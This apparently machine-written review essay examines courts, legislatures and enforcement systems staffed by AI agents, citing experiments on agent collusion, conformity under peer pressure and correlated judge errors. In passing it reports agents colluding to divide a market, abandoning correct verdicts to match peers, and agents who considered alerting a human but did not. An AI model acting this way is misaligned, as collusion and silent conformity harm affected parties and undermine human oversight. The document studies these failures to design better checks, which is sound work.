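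A month earlier, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) described a related system with a judicial body, the Judicial DAO. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, runs by rules written into blockchain programs.) An independent check inspects each result before release and passes suspected violations to this body, which investigates and can trigger financial penalties. If the check finds nothing unusual, the result is released and the judges never see the case, so the first objection has to come from the check. The paper illustrates the system with an imagined cross-border financial settlement and reports no experiment.

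*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) leaves agents out of enforcement. A public rule graph lists the states an agent can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the events that move it from one to another. One program looks for violations using fixed thresholds and another applies the penalties, and neither calls a language model. No agent has to object for a penalty to be applied, but behaviour that crosses no threshold is not penalised.

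*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes a court to interpret the constitutions that AI companies write for their models. Five to seven full-time human employees would act as judges. Users could flag a response with a button, and the model could flag cases in which it was unsure how its rules applied. An AI system would filter the flags, perhaps requiring a minimum number of users to raise the same issue, and the court would choose its cases from those that remained. The judges would investigate for themselves instead of hearing two opposing sides. Members of the public could submit briefs, and the company would use the published opinions to train later models.

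This court hears a case only if a user or a model flags a problem. Its judges are human, so conformity among agents matters mainly before a case reaches them. The model has to treat its own reading of a rule as possibly wrong, and the sorting system has to keep unusual complaints. Requiring a minimum number of flags would save time, but it would also discard correct complaints that only one person made.

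*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulates a small state with ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The legislators have to oppose bad bills. In some versions, a charter in their prompts tells them to include minorities and state trade-offs openly, and the mediator steers them towards compromise. The paper describes no further check on a bill that all the legislators support.

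### What the experiments measured

Only two of these five proposals come with experimental results, and neither set of results includes a measure of dissent.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of agents run competing firms that each made two products. The agents could raise their profits by dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product. Across 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules, 44.4% with a written ban in the prompt and 5.6% with automatic enforcement. Among pairs of GPT-5 mini agents, average collusion was higher with the written ban than without it. The enforcement program issued 427 fines and acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. It fined firms for much the same market patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that penalties can suppress a harm that a program can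 measure, at least between two firms. It does not show whether either agent would have objected to the other's plan.

In the simulated state, a rule-based program scored the agents' speeches and bills for power-seeking language. The score fell from 1.85 with a minimal charter and free debate to 0.92 with the fuller charter, and to 0.45 with the mediator added as well. Enacted policies rose from 2 to 9. Because the score measured language, the charter may have changed the agents' vocabulary more than their conduct. Srinivasan and Patapati also count lower polarization as an improvement, so a legislature whose members gave in to the mediator would score as well as one whose members were persuaded. They used only a few runs per design.

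AgentCity is the only one of the five with a planned measure of dissent, but its experiments were still in progress in the April 2026 paper. Ruan and Zhang predict that at least 30% of dissenting proposals will reach the ballot and win more than 10% of first preferences. The presiding agent has a duty to preserve minority positions, which should help dissenting proposals reach the ballot whether or not members think independently. Ruan and Zhang also predict that members' rankings will change during debate, and they interpret unchanged rankings as a sign of rubber-stamping. But members who conformed to the majority would change their rankings too. The planned test also replaces the human judges with fixed decision rules, so it can't show whether people would notice a bad law.

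Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) did find agents voting against proposals in *Emergence World*, where they ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days. Agents had to be at the town hall to vote, and a proposal needed 70% approval to pass. In the town that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Gemini 3 Flash agents approved between 55% and 85%, which Akkil and colleagues consider healthy. A town with a mixture of models voted most but came close to gridlock, with approval near 55%. GPT-5-mini agents never voted, and all of them died; all the Grok 4.1 Fast agents died too. These figures come from one representative run of each town and don't show whether agents were right to vote no.

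### Three judges and a draft opinion

The following numbers are illustrative. Three judges each reach the right verdict 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote without consulting one another, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now one judge writes a draft opinion, and the other two read it before voting. Each still works out a verdict, but drops it half the time if it contradicts the draft. When the draft is right, each of the other judges supports it 90% of the time, and it loses only if both oppose it. When the draft is wrong, each opposes it with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and both have to do so to overturn it:

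0.8 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.824

| | Judges vote independently | Two judges read the draft first |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict is right | 89.6% | 82.4% |
| Right draft survives | 96% | 99% |
| Wrong draft loses | 64% | 16% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 10% |

The panel is now only slightly better than one judge working alone. It is a little less likely to overturn a correct draft, but its chance of overturning a wrong one falls from 64% to 16%. Unanimous decisions also rise from 52% to 72% of cases and become less informative.

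Reading the draft could still help if judges dropped mistaken objections more readily than sound ones. Judges who dropped half of their mistaken objections would beat the independent panel only if they dropped fewer than about 10% of their sound ones. In live debates studied by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o agents gave up 24% of their right answers and corrected 33% of their wrong ones, compared at equal levels of peer support. If judges reading a draft did the same, the panel would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 89.6% for independent votes.

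### The argument from experiments to institutions

The example assumes that judges yield. The argument that real agent courts and legislatures would have this problem needs five premises:

1. The body depends on members who notice a mistake and object.
2. Members learn one another's views before casting their final votes.
3. Agents in that position often give up right answers, and a majority sways them whether or not it is right.
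4. Members that run on similar models make similar mistakes even before they communicate.
5. Courts and legislatures are enough like the experiments for the results to carry over.

If all five are true, a unanimous ruling is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of judges, and a legislature can pass a bad law unopposed even when most of its members would have rejected it if they had voted separately.

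AgentCity's legislature and the simulated state depend heavily on agents raising objections, while automatic enforcement against collusion does not depend on them. Designers can choose whether members communicate before a vote, and they have a reason to allow it, because members may hold different information.

There is strong evidence that small models yield to a unanimous scripted majority. The evidence from live debates is mixed, and corrections sometimes outnumber new errors. Experiments with panels of judges resemble a court more closely. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), three AI judges deliberated after hearing a debate. On single-model panels, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their verdict, a much higher rate than in the majority, and these changes were unrelated to which side was right. Mixed panels did better, but panels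 of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether programs were correct. After the judges saw one another's verdicts and reasons once, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one point. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. These figures cover the 291 of 600 cases in which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and these cases were easier than average. About 80% of the rise still occurred when judges reconsidered without seeing their peers, so peer influence explains only part of it. Whatever the cause, a second vote in a court hides disagreement that the first vote revealed.

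Several experiments support the claim that similar models share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that its ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Mixing model families may not be enough, since the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven families. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted the results of tests comparing two versions of a product. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results.

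### Objections and replies

The last premise is the weakest. Many of the highest conformity rates come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which a court would have little reason to use. Newer models differ widely, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that agent judges yield at some fixed rate, and designers need to test the particular models they will use in the roles those models will have.

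Stronger models and models that reason at length often defer less to other agents. They may still agree too easily, because Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more closely correlated among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. A court of such judges might have few disagreements to suppress. Step-by-step reasoning can also make agents worse at accepting corrections, and it reduced the benefit of discussion when agents held different clues, as judges do when each has read a different part of the evidence.

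Another objection is that none of these results comes from a working agent court, and most of the experiments were quizzes. A court often has to apply a vague rule to an unusual case, and two careful judges may disagree without either being wrong. Agreement can then be valuable in itself, because other agents need to know which reading of a rule applies. A court can also let its judges run programs and read documents. Scripted-peer tests rarely allowed this, and such tools made code reviewers more useful. But agents yield most when they are unsure, and vague rules give them more to be unsure about. Uncertainty may not always lead to yielding, though, since Qian's committees hardly changed their positions on political questions.

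The strongest objection is that code or people can do the checking. Automatic fines worked where written instructions had failed, and a program applies its rules no matter how many agents disagree. But it enforces only what someone has specified. AgentCity's automatic review can reject a law that exceeds its budget, but it will pass a foolish law that stays within it.

People can judge what the code leaves out if the case reaches them. Ruan and Zhang assume that enough human judges will act competently and in good faith, and acknowledge that accountability would otherwise become a rubber stamp. Their panel can review records without waiting for an alert, but it can't read everything a thousand agents do. If it relies on agents to raise concerns, the Hugging Face incident is discouraging, because several agents considered alerting a human but none did. Human judges are also open to group pressure,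 as Asch's subjects were.

The argument therefore holds best for bodies in which agents both make and check decisions that no program can test. Conformity among agents does less damage where code or people can actually stop a decision.

### Who speaks first, and who has rank

Every member can record an opinion, with reasons, before reading anyone else's, so that nobody has to speak first. AgentCity's straw poll comes close, but if members see the totals, the poll may work like an early vote. In Shu's experiment, verdicts without reasons produced more than 90% of the rise in unanimity. Random speaking order stops one member from always going first, but the first speaker in any given debate can still sway the rest. If members must speak in turn, the theory of information cascades gives a reason not to start with the strongest member, whom the others are likely to copy.

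A briefing that every member reads before voting can sway the votes as a first speaker can. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* isolates this risk by keeping the panel and the voting rule fixed and adding one shared cue before the vote.

AgentCity's performance data would be a cue of this kind. A designer could measure its effect with that 2026 paper's method, comparing the same panel's votes with and without the briefing.

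Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. AgentCity gives each agent one vote regardless of reputation, but it records reputations on a public ledger, where other members can presumably look them up. Those scores measure how well an agent carries out tasks, which may be a poor guide to its judgment of a proposed law. A legislature that wants past performance to count could instead show how often each speaker's earlier judgments proved right, without showing the speaker's name or title.

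### Draft opinions and ballots

A court can avoid the problem in the three-judge example by choosing who writes the opinion after the judges have voted. If it needs an earlier draft to save work, the other judges can record their own conclusions before they read it. A judge who then switches should have to name the fact or argument responsible. This rule may produce little more than polite stock phrases. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, agents acted on criticism less often once they had to acknowledge it. A reason that someone else can check, such as a clause in a contract or a failed test, is harder to fake.

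Hiding votes until everyone has voted, then making them public, stops members from copying early votes, but members still face the pressure of a named vote. Permanent secrecy would remove that pressure but make members somewhat less accountable. AgentCity, for example, needs access to members' full rankings because it compares them to detect groups that vote together. Its calculations assume that honest members' rankings are unrelated, so several honest agents running on the same model could look like a conspiracy. Showing individual rankings only to human auditors would preserve the check while keeping members from seeing one another's rankings. No ballot can recover an objection that a member has abandoned. Ni and Zou looked for internal traces of such objections, but counting those traces barely helped.

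The wording of a ballot can matter more than its secrecy. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents share a simulated fishery and write their laws as short programs. Before each vote, software previews the law's effects. In one test, agents voted on a fixed law that removed one member. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Two thirds of voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most understood what the law would do. A legislature could reduce this effect by making every ballot state whom a law might harm and when, although naming the future victim closed less than half of the gap.

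### Appeals and second chambers

If the appeal judges are more copies of the same model and can see the first ruling, they are likely to repeat it. They need something different, such as new evidence, other models or the case file without the verdict.

They also need enough power to change the result. Shu tested this by replacing one of the seven judges' votes with the result of a partial software test. Before the judges saw one another's views, the replacement changed the verdict in 8 of 2,037 trials, correcting it each time. After one round of discussion, it changed none. One replaced vote can reverse a seven-judge verdict only when the judges have split four to three, and discussion had nearly eliminated such splits.

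*RAILS* (2026), a design for settling transactions between agents, has a similar weakness. A human arbiter joins when the verifiers can't reach a required level of confidence, and the arbiter's view counts as one more vote. If the verifiers were confident but wrong, the case would never reach the arbiter. A party can still appeal within a set period, which sends the case back to the verifiers with any new evidence. A safer rule would let a failed test or a proven factual error reopen a case regardless of the vote. The court could also use the judges' first opinions, instead of their final vote, to decide which cases to refer to people. In Shu's experiment, the judges had disagreed before discussion in two thirds of the cases the panel got wrong.

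A second chamber helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two independent chambers blocks 90% of bad laws and 10% of good ones. One chamber alone lets through 10% of bad laws. Together they let through 1%, but they block 19% of good laws. If the second chamber approves half the laws it receives simply because the first one passed them, 5.5% of bad laws get through. Shared errors would weaken the second chamber further, even if it never saw the first chamber's vote. A second chamber would help more than a larger first one if it used different models, saw different evidence or answered a narrower question, such as whether a law harms anyone outside the legislature.

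### The cost of too much opposition

Agents in the same fishery rejected nearly everything that might have saved them. When fish were plentiful, letting agents make laws raised the share of communities that survived without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%, although this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed removing named members, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed, compared with about a quarter of all proposals.

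Opposition was only part of the problem, since letting one agent enact laws alone raised survival only to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance. Refusing to expel a colleague is also not clearly a mistake, because when communities started with a shared reserve, 27.5% survived without starvation, nearly all of them with all five members.

Objections also take time, and a body that can't reach a decision needs a default. If a proposed law fails, the old rule stays in force. If an appeal runs out of time, the first ruling stands. In *RAILS*, a dispute that no one can resolve closes without a settlement. Each default favours one side, so the level of agreement a body requires should depend on whether a wrong change or a wrong refusal would do more harm. A law that deletes records or expels a member should need more agreement than a trial rule that expires after a week, because its effects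 are harder to undo.

### Evidence of real disagreement

A count of votes against proposals can't show that members are using their own judgment. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, yet the town with 98% approval recorded no crimes and kept all ten members alive. If nine in ten proposals are sound, careful voters will approve about nine in ten. A member told to oppose everything would lower the approval rate without improving any decision.

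Compared with opinions recorded later, those that members record before any contact with one another are better evidence, especially if they differ in their reasons as well as their verdicts. Even then, members that run on the same model may differ only because of random variation in their output. An objection carries more weight if it identifies an error that others can confirm.

A designer can test for this by mixing cases with known answers, some sound and some with a planted fault, into the real ones. The designer could then count how many faults members notice on their own, how many of those objections survive discussion, how many change the result, and how many sound cases the body rejects. A legislature that approves 98% of ordinary proposals but rejects most of the planted bad ones is judging proposals on their merits, while one that rejects 30% of proposals whether or not they are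 faulty is not.
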